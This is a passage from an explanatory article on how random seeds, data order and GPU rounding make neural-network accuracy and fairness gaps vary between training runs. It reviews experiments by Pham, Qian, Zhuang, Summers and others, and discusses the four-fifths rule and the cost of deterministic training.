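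On a computer, shuffling can still change the total. Suppose the batch contains the three contributions from the rounding example, and the program adds them in the order they arrive. The total is 1 if the order is $a, b, c$, but 1.00000012 if it is $b, c, a$. Zhuang and colleagues therefore count shuffling as a source of algorithmic noise and also as an often overlooked source of implementation noise. This implementation noise can occur even on a TPU, a chip designed to compute the same way every time, because the shuffle changes the input.

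This complicates the rule that seeds control only algorithmic noise. If the hardware and software are deterministic, repeating the seed repeats both the shuffle and the rounding. How to label the rounding noise depends on whether one classifies noise by its cause, as Zhuang and colleagues do here, or by what controls it. Changing the shuffle always changes the rounding too. With ordinary batches, it also changes which examples are averaged together and which ones come last, and these changes initially disturb training much more than the rounding does. If training uses dropout or augmentation, a new order may also pair the examples with different random numbers.

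### Accuracy in fixed-seed runs in 2020

Pham and colleagues measured the effect of these sources on six image classifiers, using software current in 2020. They trained each classifier 16 times with all the noise present and 16 times with fixed seeds, and repeated this for 11 combinations of library versions. The table shows the largest difference in accuracy between the best and worst of 16 runs, in percentage points.

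| Network | Weights | Task | All noise present | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | Handwritten digits | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 69,362 | Handwritten digits | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | Handwritten digits | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | Photographs, 10 classes | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | Photographs, 10 classes | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36,536,884 | Photographs, 100 classes | 2.8 | 2.9 |

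Fixing the seeds made no detectable difference to the spread for the three larger networks. Pham and colleagues suggest that errors may propagate further in more complex networks, which would explain why fixed-seed runs varied more as the networks grew. But the smaller networks also had a much easier task, on which they could reach about 99% accuracy, so size may not be the reason.

The 90.4-point figure for LeNet5 comes from four runs that learned almost nothing. Their accuracy was between 8.6% and 19.7%, and guessing would give about 10%. Pham and colleagues attribute these failures to the initial weights. All 16 fixed-seed runs shared the same initial weights, so their small spread of 1.2 points was measured from only one starting point, which happened to be successful. All 16 might have failed with a different seed.

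Language model training can also fail by chance. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) trained four models on data with added noise, changing only the seed. The loss rose and did not recover in two of them, while the other two stayed stable. On clean data, none of 20 seeds failed this way. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and found that the results often did not follow a normal distribution. Forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually poor runs as image classifiers. A mean and standard deviation from five seeds could easily miss such runs.

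Pham and colleagues' most striking fixed-seed results come from WRN-28-10. Across 16 runs, its overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, and its accuracy on photographs of camels from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set contained only 21 camels, so the worst run recognised 8 and the best 19. Pham and colleagues argue that the small number of images doesn't explain the difference, because the other classes had similar numbers. But that means all 100 classes were small, and camels were the most extreme of them.

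The overall range is less of an outlier. It averaged more than 2 points over the 11 library combinations and never fell below 1.6. But the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.7 points, and independent errors on 2,500 test images could produce one of up to about 0.8. Jordan's explanation of run-to-run variance could therefore apply here too, and the models may have been about equally good overall but got different photographs right.

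Such a spread can reverse a comparison between two networks. ResNet56 averaged 91.2% over its fixed-seed runs and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, so a researcher who trained each network once could have concluded that ResNet38 was better.

Some of the variation may come from the choice of when to stop. Pham and colleagues kept the model from the epoch that did best on the validation data. In two fixed-seed runs of ResNet56, that epoch came after 2,986 and 7,324 seconds of training. So a small numerical difference could lead them to keep a model from a very different stage of training.

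### Training on many GPUs

Developers of large models divide the work among many GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU has a copy of the model and computes gradients on its share of the batch, and the GPUs add their gradients together. Riach found in 2019 that training on two GPUs was repeatable but training on more was not. The software was combining partial gradients as they became ready, in an order that changed from step to step. Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the sum of three or more numbers, but not the sum of two.

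To make their 2026 language model reproducible, Donaghy and colleagues had to fix the order of the additions inside each GPU, the batches across GPUs, and the additions between GPUs. With ordinary data-loading software, changing the number of GPUs changes the batch order, so a run that loses a machine and continues on fewer GPUs may process the remaining data in a different order even with the same seed. They avoided this by defining one sequence of training text before dividing it among the GPUs. Because their results also had to match across different makes of chip, training ran at about a fifth of the normal speed.

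The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) identifies three sources of non-determinism in the training of a large language model. One is the backward pass of attention, where parts of the GPU add their contributions to shared totals in an order that can vary between runs. *DASH* (2026), which proposes a faster way to keep that order fixed, describes bit-for-bit repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry.

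Randomness also comes from the model's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks spread over different GPUs. During the backward pass, several GPUs may write to the same area of memory at once. Timing determines where each one's data end up, and therefore the order in which the software adds them. The third source is matrix multiplication with very small batches. To keep the GPU busy, the software splits one long sum into parts, and a simple implementation adds the parts as they arrive. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with all three sources by keeping contributions separate and adding them in a fixed order.

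When a model is too big for one GPU, several GPUs may share each layer. Using four GPUs instead of two changes how the numbers in each sum are grouped. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows how this affects reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from how well they score. One program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights. If the two programs group their sums differently, they can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same text, so the model learns from its answers as though a slightly different model had written them.

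In large-scale training, rounding can be deliberately random. To halve the data that GPUs exchange, DeepSeek's engineers converted some gradients to 16 bits by stochastic rounding. A value a quarter of the way from one storable number to the next has a one-in-four chance of rounding up, so the errors average out over many updates. This rounding is algorithmic noise, and Donaghy and colleagues note that it can be repeatable if a suitable seeded generator supplies the random numbers.

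## How much a fairness gap moves when the seed is fixed

The fixed-seed experiments of Pham and colleagues measured variation in accuracy but not in fairness gaps. Qian and colleagues measured how much fairness gaps vary by retraining the systems from the four papers in their literature survey that came with working code. These papers provided 22 mitigation methods and five baselines, which are systems trained without any attempt to reduce a fairness gap. Training each of the 27 systems 16 times with one fixed seed produced 432 image classifiers.

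The table shows how much disparate impact varied in each task. The spread is the highest score minus the lowest across 16 runs, in percentage points.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups compared | Mitigation methods | Spread, baseline | Largest spread, mitigation methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | Which of 10 objects is shown | Colour and greyscale images | 9 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
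| MS-COCO | Which objects are in a scene | Men and women | 5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| imSitu | Which activity is shown | Men and women | 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| CelebA | Whether a face is "attractive" | Men and women | 2 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| CelebA | Whether a face is smiling | Men and women | 1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

They scored every model on seven metrics. Four of these are the demographic parity gap, disparate impact, the equal opportunity gap and the difference in false positive rates. Two "subgroup" metrics compare each group's rate with the rate for everyone and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. The last, bias amplification, measures how far a model's predictions exaggerate an imbalance in the data. In the lending example, group A made up 83.3% of the borrowers who repaid (500 of 600) and 84.4% of those the model approved (460 of 545), so bias amplification is 1.1 percentage points.

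Some of the seven metrics are redundant. With two groups, the subgroup version of demographic parity is always the ordinary gap times a constant, which is 0.32 in the lending example. In the two CelebA tasks, the true positive and false positive gaps are identical because Qian and colleagues average each metric over a model's classes, and a false positive for "smiling" is a missed case of "not smiling".

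### From no spread to 12.6 points

The largest spread came from a method that adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss. The shares of men and women whom the model labelled attractive differed by 27.3 percentage points in one run and by 39.9 in another with the same seed. The average over the 16 runs was 35.2, according to a later poster by Qian and colleagues, and the standard deviation was 2.9.

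The 16 models must have differed in how they treated men and women generally. Jordan's explanation, that models of equal quality get different test images right, can't account for a spread this large. CelebA's standard test set has nearly 20,000 photographs, with more than 5,000 of each sex, so if predictions on different photographs varied independently between runs, the gap would have a standard deviation of at most 1 point.

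The 11.8-point spread in disparate impact, from 21.3% to 33.1%, occurred with gradient reversal, a method that trains the main network so that a second network cannot identify an image's group from the main network's internal signals. The groups were colour and greyscale pictures of animals and vehicles, so the spread shows variation in a fairness metric, not unfairness to people.

Most systems varied much less. For disparate impact, the median spread was 1.8 points, and only four of the 27 systems, all using mitigation methods, exceeded 4 points. No baseline exceeded 2.6, and the baseline for smiling faces had the same score in all 16 runs to one decimal place, perhaps because that network used only operations that repeat exactly. Implementation noise had large effects mostly with particular mitigation methods.

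Some single-class results look much worse. In four of the six MS-COCO systems, disparate impact for at least one object was 0% in one run and 100% in another. Qian and colleagues compare this to a loan model that treats all races equally in one run and rejects every applicant of one race in the next.

The comparison is misleading because disparate impact is a ratio, and ratios become unstable when a model rarely predicts a label. Suppose a model finds a toaster in one of 1,000 photographs of men and one of 1,000 photographs of women, so disparate impact is 0%. If the next model misses the toaster in the woman's photograph, disparate impact rises to 100%, although the two rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

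Something like this must have happened in the MS-COCO baseline, where no object's demographic parity gap moved by more than 1.6 points between runs. When disparate impact was 0%, the gap was also 0. When it was 100%, the model never predicted the object for one sex, so the gap equalled the rate at which it predicted the object for the other sex. That rate was therefore at most about 1.6%. A lender with these figures would have rejected every applicant of one race and at least 98% of everyone else.

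### The 20% threshold and the four-fifths rule

The scores of 17.9% and 20.4% were the lowest and highest from 16 runs of the mitigation method for smiling faces, and the standard deviation was 0.6 points. If the scores followed a normal distribution centred halfway between those two, about 8% of runs would exceed 20%, so a developer who trained once would probably pass but could fail by chance.

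A small spread mattered here because the scores were close to the limit. Gradient reversal had a spread nearly five times as large, but its lowest score was 21.3%, so all 16 of its models would have failed.

The 20% limit comes from the 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Failing the rule doesn't in itself make a hiring test illegal, because the employer can still defend the test by showing that it is related to the job.

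A score of 20% in the experiment also isn't quite equivalent to a ratio of four-fifths. Qian and colleagues average disparate impact over both predictions, so a hiring model's score would depend on rejections as well as selections. Suppose a model selects 90% of men and 80% of women. The ratio of selection rates is 0.89, above four-fifths. But it rejects 10% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.5. The two disparate impact scores are 11% and 50%, which average 31%, so the model passes the federal rule but fails the experiment's version. The pair of runs therefore illustrates well how a threshold can magnify a small difference, but it doesn't show that a court would have reached opposite verdicts.

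The rule allows for chance to some extent. A larger disparity may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* shows that the four-fifths comparison often flags fair procedures and misses unfair ones. For example, if two groups of 50 applicants each have a true pass rate of 50%, one group's observed rate will be below four-fifths of the other's about a quarter of the time. But a significance test on one model's decisions accounts only for chance in who applied, not for training variance.

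The legal status of the rule is changing. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on employment discrimination, discussed how existing requirements on adverse impact might apply to AI hiring tools. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent, but accepted that statistics can still be part of the evidence for intentional discrimination.

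That opinion did not abolish the rule. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules under the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but this would not bind other agencies. The EEOC's proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

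### Comparing a mitigation method with its baseline

Researchers usually want to know whether a mitigation method reduces the fairness gap, regardless of the legal limit. With 22 methods and seven metrics, Qian and colleagues could compare a method with its baseline 154 times.

A single run can be misleading about whether a method reduces bias. In one run, gradient reversal had a bias amplification of 6.1%, compared with 7.8% in one run of the baseline, so it seemed to help. Over 16 runs of each, however, gradient reversal averaged 8.7% and the baseline averaged 7.4%.

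Qian and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test to check whether such differences were due to chance. The test compares every run of one system with every run of the other, giving 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and counts how often the first system has the lower score. If the systems were equally fair, the count should be around 128. For a difference to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, one system must have the lower score in about 173 pairs. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a normal distribution, and one extreme run cannot dominate the result. Strictly, it tests whether one system tends to score lower than the other, although they describe it as a comparison of means.

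For gradient reversal the p-value was 0.0011, which implies that the baseline had the lower bias amplification in roughly 210 of the 256 pairs, and gradient reversal in the other 46 or so. A researcher who trained each system once would therefore have had about an 18% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion.

In 14 of the 154 comparisons, the mitigation method did worse on average, but some pair of runs would have shown an improvement. These 14 include cases where a misleading pair was very unlikely and cases where it was common. The two systems' scores overlapped in only 34 comparisons. In the other 120, comparing any run of the method with any run of the baseline would have given the right direction, at least for that seed.

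The methods often worked, reducing the gap in 103 comparisons. Qian and colleagues classify the effect as "huge" in 96 of these. They measure effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and count a value of 2 as huge. The standard deviation here comes from fixed-seed runs, which often barely differ. If it is 0.2 points, a reduction of 0.4 points is "huge". Such a reduction is large compared with implementation noise, but it could still be too small to matter.

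Methods that improved one metric often worsened another. Fifteen of the 22 methods made at least one metric worse, and none of those 15 improved bias amplification. Both mitigation methods for the "attractive" task equalised error rates, as designed, but increased bias amplification.

### The cost of reducing the gap

Qian and colleagues also looked for drawbacks in the 103 comparisons where the gap fell, and found at least one in 70. Accuracy fell in 54 of these, the fairness gap became more variable in 36, and accuracy became more variable in 15. Eight comparisons had all three drawbacks, and 16 had greater variability without a loss of accuracy.

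They used Levene's test to compare variability. The test measures how far each run's score is from the centre of its system's scores, then checks whether the average distance differs between the two systems by more than chance would explain. If variability had not changed, a test at the 5% level would still flag about five of 103 comparisons. It flagged 36, though a few of those may be false alarms.

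A more serious problem is that they first divided each system's fairness scores by that system's average, so the test compares relative variability. Suppose a baseline has an average gap of 10 points with a standard deviation of 1, and a mitigation method halves the gap but leaves the standard deviation at 1. Relative variability doubles from 10% to 20%, so the test can show an increase even though the scores are no more spread out. The relevant measure for a fixed legal limit is the spread in points. Some of the 36 apparent increases in variability could result from mitigation lowering the average gap.

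One mitigation method for CIFAR-10S reduced all seven metrics without a detectable loss of accuracy or increase in variability. It had the network predict an image's class and group together, then used the predicted group to correct the final choice of class.

### Range, standard deviation and a single seed

The headline figure of "12.6% fairness variance" is a range, so it depends partly on the number of runs. The table gives the expected range for draws from a normal distribution, and the right-hand column scales that range to the 2.9-point standard deviation underlying the headline figure.

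| Runs | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected range if the standard deviation is 2.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 14.5 |

The observed range of 12.6 points is 4.3 standard deviations, wider than expected from 16 runs. The lowest score was 7.9 points below the average and the highest only 4.7 above, so much of the width comes from an unusually low run. This range is also the largest of 189, one for each combination of system and metric, so its size is probably due partly to chance. The standard deviation is more useful than the range for predicting another run's score. If the scores are roughly normal, two runs of this method will typically differ by about 3.3 points.

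Qian and colleagues contrast the 12.6 points with the largest difference in accuracy that Pham and colleagues found, 2.9 points. The two figures are the extremes of separate experiments on different systems, and the larger one comes from a mitigation method, whereas Pham and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers. We therefore can't conclude that fairness is four times as variable as accuracy. Comparing fairness and accuracy across the same 16 models would be more informative.

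Using one seed also limits the conclusions about mitigation methods. The statistical tests can show that gradient reversal did worse than its baseline with that seed, but another seed might favour gradient reversal. More runs with the same seed would give a more precise average for that seed, but they would not show whether the result holds for others.

By the law of total variance, the variance of the fairness gap across runs with new seeds is at least as large as the average variance with the seed fixed. If the chosen seed was typical, the spreads measured with it are smaller than those across seeds, although they could be larger if that seed made training unusually unstable.

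All 27 systems were PyTorch image classifiers run on one model of graphics card with software from about 2020. Qian and colleagues expect similar problems in TensorFlow because it relies on many of the same NVIDIA libraries. That is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on the network and the training method. Even among these 27 systems, which shared a library and hardware, the standard deviation of disparate impact ranged from 0.0 to 3.5 points.

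## Switching the sources on and off one at a time

Qian and colleagues isolated implementation noise by holding the seed fixed, so they couldn't tell whether new initial weights or a new data order would have changed the fairness gaps more. To compare sources, researchers fix all but one, train repeatedly, and measure the spread, then repeat this for each source.

Summers and Dinneen set out the procedure formally. Each source has its own seed. To test a source, they give its seed a new value in every run and keep the others constant. Let $S_1$ be the seed for initial weights, $S_2$ the seed for data order, and $S_3$ the setting of NVIDIA's cuDNN library, with 1 meaning deterministic. Testing the initial weights over 100 runs then means using

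$$(S_1, S_2, S_3) = (1,1,1),\ (2,1,1),\ \ldots,\ (100,1,1)$$

Switching the sources on and off one at a time only works if each source draws its random numbers from a separate generator. Otherwise a new seed for the initial weights would also reshuffle the data. PyTorch tracks the state of its random numbers in less detail than the numerical library *JAX* does, so the PyTorch package described in *PyDPF* (2025) gives each module its own generator.

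Researchers also need a way to turn off implementation noise, which has no seed. Even then, the separation is imperfect, because a new data order also changes the rounding. When Zhuang and colleagues trained small networks on a TPU with all 50,000 images in one batch and changed only the data order, the models still disagreed on some test images.

### Four conditions

Zhuang and colleagues used this design to compare algorithmic noise as a whole with implementation noise as a whole:

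| Condition | Seeds | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of noise | New in each run | Ordinary |
| Algorithmic noise only | New in each run | Deterministic |
| Implementation noise only | Fixed | Ordinary |
| Control | Fixed | Deterministic |

They trained ten models per condition on most datasets and five on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Overall accuracy hardly varied. On ImageNet it averaged 76.6% in each of the three noisy conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points or less.

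Predictions for individual images varied much more. Churn, the share of test images on which two models disagree, was 14.68% with implementation noise alone, 14.89% with algorithmic noise alone, and about the same or slightly higher with both. Fixing every seed or making the software deterministic therefore did little to make the models agree when the other source of noise remained. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that there is little point in controlling only some of the noise.

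The standard deviations are less reliable than the churn figures. On one type of GPU, a small network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.41 points from algorithmic noise and 0.31 from implementation noise. On another type, the figures were 0.85 and 0.16. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value, so much of the difference between the GPUs could be chance.

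The network's design also affected the variance. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, reduced the standard deviation of the small network's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 points.

### Differences between groups

In the experiment most relevant to fairness, Zhuang and colleagues used CelebA to measure how much each group's accuracy and error rates varied across ten runs. The table shows the standard deviations, in percentage points, with both kinds of noise present.

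| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.537 |
| Male | 0.049 | 0.039 | 2.475 |
| Female | 0.062 | 0.133 | 0.527 |
| Young | 0.050 | 0.077 | 0.585 |
| Old | 0.151 | 0.122 | 0.815 |

Accuracy on the Old group varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy, and the Male group's false negative rate varied 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. The variation in the false negative rate matters much more in practice, even though the two ratios are similar. A standard deviation of 0.15 points in accuracy would rarely matter, but when the standard deviation of the false negative rate is 2.5 points, the rates from two runs typically differ by about 2.8 points.

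These figures describe each group's rates, but they also limit how much the gap between groups could have varied. The standard deviation of a difference between two rates can't be smaller than the difference between their standard deviations or larger than the sum. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates must therefore have had a standard deviation between 1.9 and 3.0 points.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the larger spreads to under-representation. Men made up 42% of the training photographs, but few of them had the positive label, which appears from the counts to be blond hair. Only 1,387 men had it, compared with 22,880 women. The false negative rate depends only on people who have the label. The false positive rate depends on everyone else, and it varied less for men than for women. So the number of relevant examples seems to matter more than the size of the group.

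If the test set had the same proportions, it contained about 170 photographs of men with the label, and 2.5 points is about four of them. Some of the spread may therefore reflect the small number of test images rather than lasting differences between the models.

### How small changes grow

It may seem odd that rounding errors can cause as much disagreement as an entirely new set of initial weights. Summers and Dinneen looked for an explanation by training a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, 100 times per condition:

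| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

In the last condition, they held everything else fixed and changed one randomly chosen weight to the next number a 32-bit format can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the two models were still different, though both were about 90% accurate.

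A slightly different weight gives a slightly different gradient, which makes the next weights differ a little more. In a network that amplifies such differences, any disturbance can eventually send training to a different solution. Removing three of the four sources doesn't help if the fourth alone can do this.

The sensitivity persisted beyond the start of training. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting one source vary, and the finished models differed almost as much as when it varied from the start. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, slightly altering one weight never changed a test prediction, but adding one hidden layer was enough to make accuracy vary.

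Jordan repeated the experiment using separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, with 4,000 runs per condition. After one epoch of training, varying a single source produced 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for all three sources together. Varying either of the other two sources alone also produced about the full spread.

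So the apparent importance of a source can depend on how long training lasts, which may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether initial weights or data order mattered more. The results from Jordan and from Summers and Dinneen concern accuracy and churn, so they don't rule out a dominant source for fairness gaps. Ganesh and colleagues later found that data order was the dominant source for those gaps.

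### Why the shares do not add up

In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the variances from each of the four sources alone add up to 3.2 times the variance with all four present, so the sources do not contribute separate shares of the total variance.

For example, suppose the fairness gap depends on two seeds, one for initial weights and one for data order. The gap is 4 points if both seeds are odd or both are even, and 8 points otherwise. Whether we vary one seed or both, gaps of 4 and 8 occur equally often, so the variance is 4. Fixing just one seed therefore doesn't reduce the variance, even though varying either seed alone produces all of it.

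For any two independent sources $A$ and $B$, the variance of the gap $G$ has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = V_A + V_B + V_{AB}$$

$V_A$ is the variance in the gap due to $A$ after averaging over $B$, and $V_B$ is the same with $A$ and $B$ swapped. $V_{AB}$ is their interaction, the part that depends on the particular combination. Varying $A$ alone produces a variance of $V_A + V_{AB}$, averaged over the fixed values of $B$. Varying $B$ alone likewise produces $V_B + V_{AB}$, so adding the two counts the interaction twice. In the example with odd and even seeds, $V_A$ and $V_B$ are both 0 and the interaction is 4.

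Real data can be split in the same way. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 using a CPU, where they were able to eliminate implementation noise:

| Held fixed | Churn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.96% |
| Initial weights | 5.74% |
| Data order and augmentation | 7.87% |
| All of these | 0% |

The formula also applies to churn, because the chance that two runs disagree on an image equals the sum, over all classes, of the variance in whether a run predicts that class. Fixing the initial weights removed 2.22 points of churn, and fixing the data order and augmentation removed 0.09. The remaining 5.65 points, or 71% of the total, came from the interaction.

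The share of churn attributed to data order and augmentation depends on whether the initial weights are already fixed. Fixing data order and augmentation removed 1% of the churn while the initial weights still varied, but it removed the remaining 72% once the initial weights had been fixed.

When Bhojanapalli and colleagues held constant every source of randomness they could, churn on a GPU was still 3.7%, and the models' weights began to differ within 100 updates. Implementation noise alone therefore produced substantial churn, but it did not come as close to producing the full amount as it did in Summers and Dinneen's experiments.

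### Separating the sources in image generators

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) applied the design to models that generate images. They scored each model by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better. These models have a third source of algorithmic noise besides initial weights and data order, because training adds fresh random noise to the images at every update. Each condition had 24 or 25 models.

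| What varied | Standard deviation of FID | Variance | Relative to total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added at each update | 0.336 | 0.113 | 59% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 0.086 | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 0.049 | 25% |
| Sum of the three variances | | 0.248 | 129% |
| All three together | 0.438 | 0.192 | 100% |

The separate variances sum to about 29% more than the total variance. Dufour and colleagues report an excess of 14% because they take the square root of the summed variances, 0.50, and compare it with the total standard deviation, 0.44. They also report that the three sources reproduce 77%, 67% and 51% of the total standard deviation. Those percentages would add to more than 100% even if the sources didn't interact, because the standard deviations of independent sources don't simply add. Standard deviations of 3 and 4, for example, combine to make 5.

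The 29% excess is weak evidence of interaction on its own. With about 25 models per condition, each variance has a standard error of roughly 29% of its value. The excess is 0.056 and its standard error is about 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment provides better evidence that the sources interact. Dufour and colleagues combined 10 sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of data order and added noise. Without interaction, the same initial weights would be best in every pairing, apart from a little measurement error. The set with the best average score came first in only 5 of the 15. Agreement between the 15 rankings was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some initial weights were better than others, but how well they did depended heavily on the data order and noise.

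Implementation noise had very little effect on these scores. When Dufour and colleagues fixed all the seeds and trained 24 times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.047, which accounts for about 1% of the total variance. The trained weights still differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size. So the finding that any disturbance produces the full spread does not hold for every kind of network and every measure.

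### What a share of the variance can mean

There are two useful ways to define a source's share of the variance. The first is the variance that remains when only that source varies, divided by the total variance. This share includes the source's interactions with everything else. The second is the fraction of the variance that disappears when a developer fixes that source and lets the others vary, which excludes the interactions. A developer who wants to know whether fixing the data order would stabilise a fairness gap needs the second figure, because a large value for the first shows only that data order can change the gap by itself.

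Comparing standard deviations adds further confusion. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained a classifier 50 times with the same seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 74% as large with the same seed as with different seeds, and they concluded that GPU noise dominated the other sources.

In terms of variance, the figure is 0.74 squared, or 55%. Fixing the seeds removed the other 45%, and the square root of 0.45 is 0.67. By the same reasoning, GPU noise would account for 74% of the standard deviation and the seeds for 67%. The two contributions were fairly close, and the estimate for GPU noise came from only one seed, which may not have been typical.

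### What deterministic modes guarantee

All of these comparisons depend on being able to switch off implementation noise. The main deep-learning libraries now have settings for this, but their guarantees are limited.

TensorFlow guarantees that an operation will give exactly the same output each time it runs with the same inputs on the same hardware, provided users also set the seeds. PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces non-deterministic operations where it can and stops with an error where no replacement exists, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds.

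JAX relies on a compiler called XLA, and the OpenXLA project documents two XLA settings for GPUs. One turns off the speed tests that XLA uses to choose routines when it compiles a program. The other excludes non-deterministic operations, such as those that use atomic additions. A developer needs both because a program can vary between runs even when XLA chooses the same routines.

Even with deterministic mode on, some operations may not be repeatable. *PyDPF* warns that this is true of PyTorch's cumulative sum on GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, its TAO training toolkit sets PyTorch to issue a warning instead of stopping when an operation has no deterministic version. Training then continues with some noise, and a user who ignores the warning may think the noise is gone.

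NVIDIA expects identical results only with the same GPU architecture, library versions and number of GPUs. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* adds that the way the work is divided among the GPUs must also stay the same. With so many conditions, checking that runs match is safer than trusting the setting. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) checks this by computing a short digital fingerprint of each trained model's weights and comparing the fingerprints across runs.

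### What determinism costs

Deterministic software is usually slower because it cannot use some of the fastest routines. The cost depends on the network, the hardware and how strong a guarantee the developer wants:

| Work | What was deterministic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | cuDNN operations | About 15% slower |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Ten common image networks in TensorFlow | 101% to 211% of normal GPU time |
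| Zhuang and colleagues | A test network with large filters, on an older GPU | 746% of normal GPU time |
| *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* | All operations, using PyTorch's general setting | 20% to 30% more training time |
| *DASH* | The backward pass of attention | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| Donaghy and colleagues | A language model's training, repeatable on different makes of chip | About 5 times the normal cost |

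Zhuang and colleagues call the 746% an "overhead", but normal time is 100% on their scale, so training took about seven and a half times as long. This extreme case came from a six-layer network with 7×7 filters on a P100, a GPU from 2016. The same network took 241% of normal time on a V100 and 196% on a T4, both newer GPUs. MobileNet, a network designed to be small and fast, took only 101%.

Developers can sometimes avoid most of the slowdown. In the medical study, one operation caused the non-determinism in the comparison network. Replacing it added about 1% to training time, compared with 20% to 30% for the general setting. *DASH* reorganises the work in the backward pass of attention so that the GPU is idle for less time, which makes the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast.

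Training on many GPUs brings further costs. AMD lists several, including slower communication between GPUs and the loss of speed improvements from PyTorch's compiler.

### Repeatable and representative results

Deterministic software makes a fairness gap repeatable for a given seed, but that gap may not be typical of the training procedure. In the CelebA experiment, the false negative rate for men had a standard deviation of 1.8 points even when the software was deterministic and only the seeds varied. Retraining with another seed would typically move the rate by about 2 points.

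A new GPU or library version can also break repeatability, and in a network that amplifies small differences, it may change the results about as much as a new seed would. For the same reason, a mitigation method and its baseline don't stay matched for long just because they share a seed. If the method changes the loss, the weights can differ from the first update onward.

For estimating a method's typical fairness gap, the extra computing time that determinism requires may be better used for more runs. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs and determinism doubles the training time. Then 20 ordinary runs would take as long as 10 deterministic ones, but the standard error of the average gap would be 0.67 points instead of 0.95. Determinism is more useful for finding bugs, confirming that published code produces a published model, and isolating sources of noise.

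Summers and Dinneen reduced the spread itself by averaging the predictions of five separately trained models. This lowered variability by 67% on average across their measures but took five times as much training. Averaging the predictions of five models saved at different points in a single run lowered it by 48% without extra training. The standard deviation of accuracy fell less, from 0.26 to 0.19 points, and Summers and Dinneen did not test whether fairness gaps became more stable.

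## Data order as the main source of variance in fairness gaps

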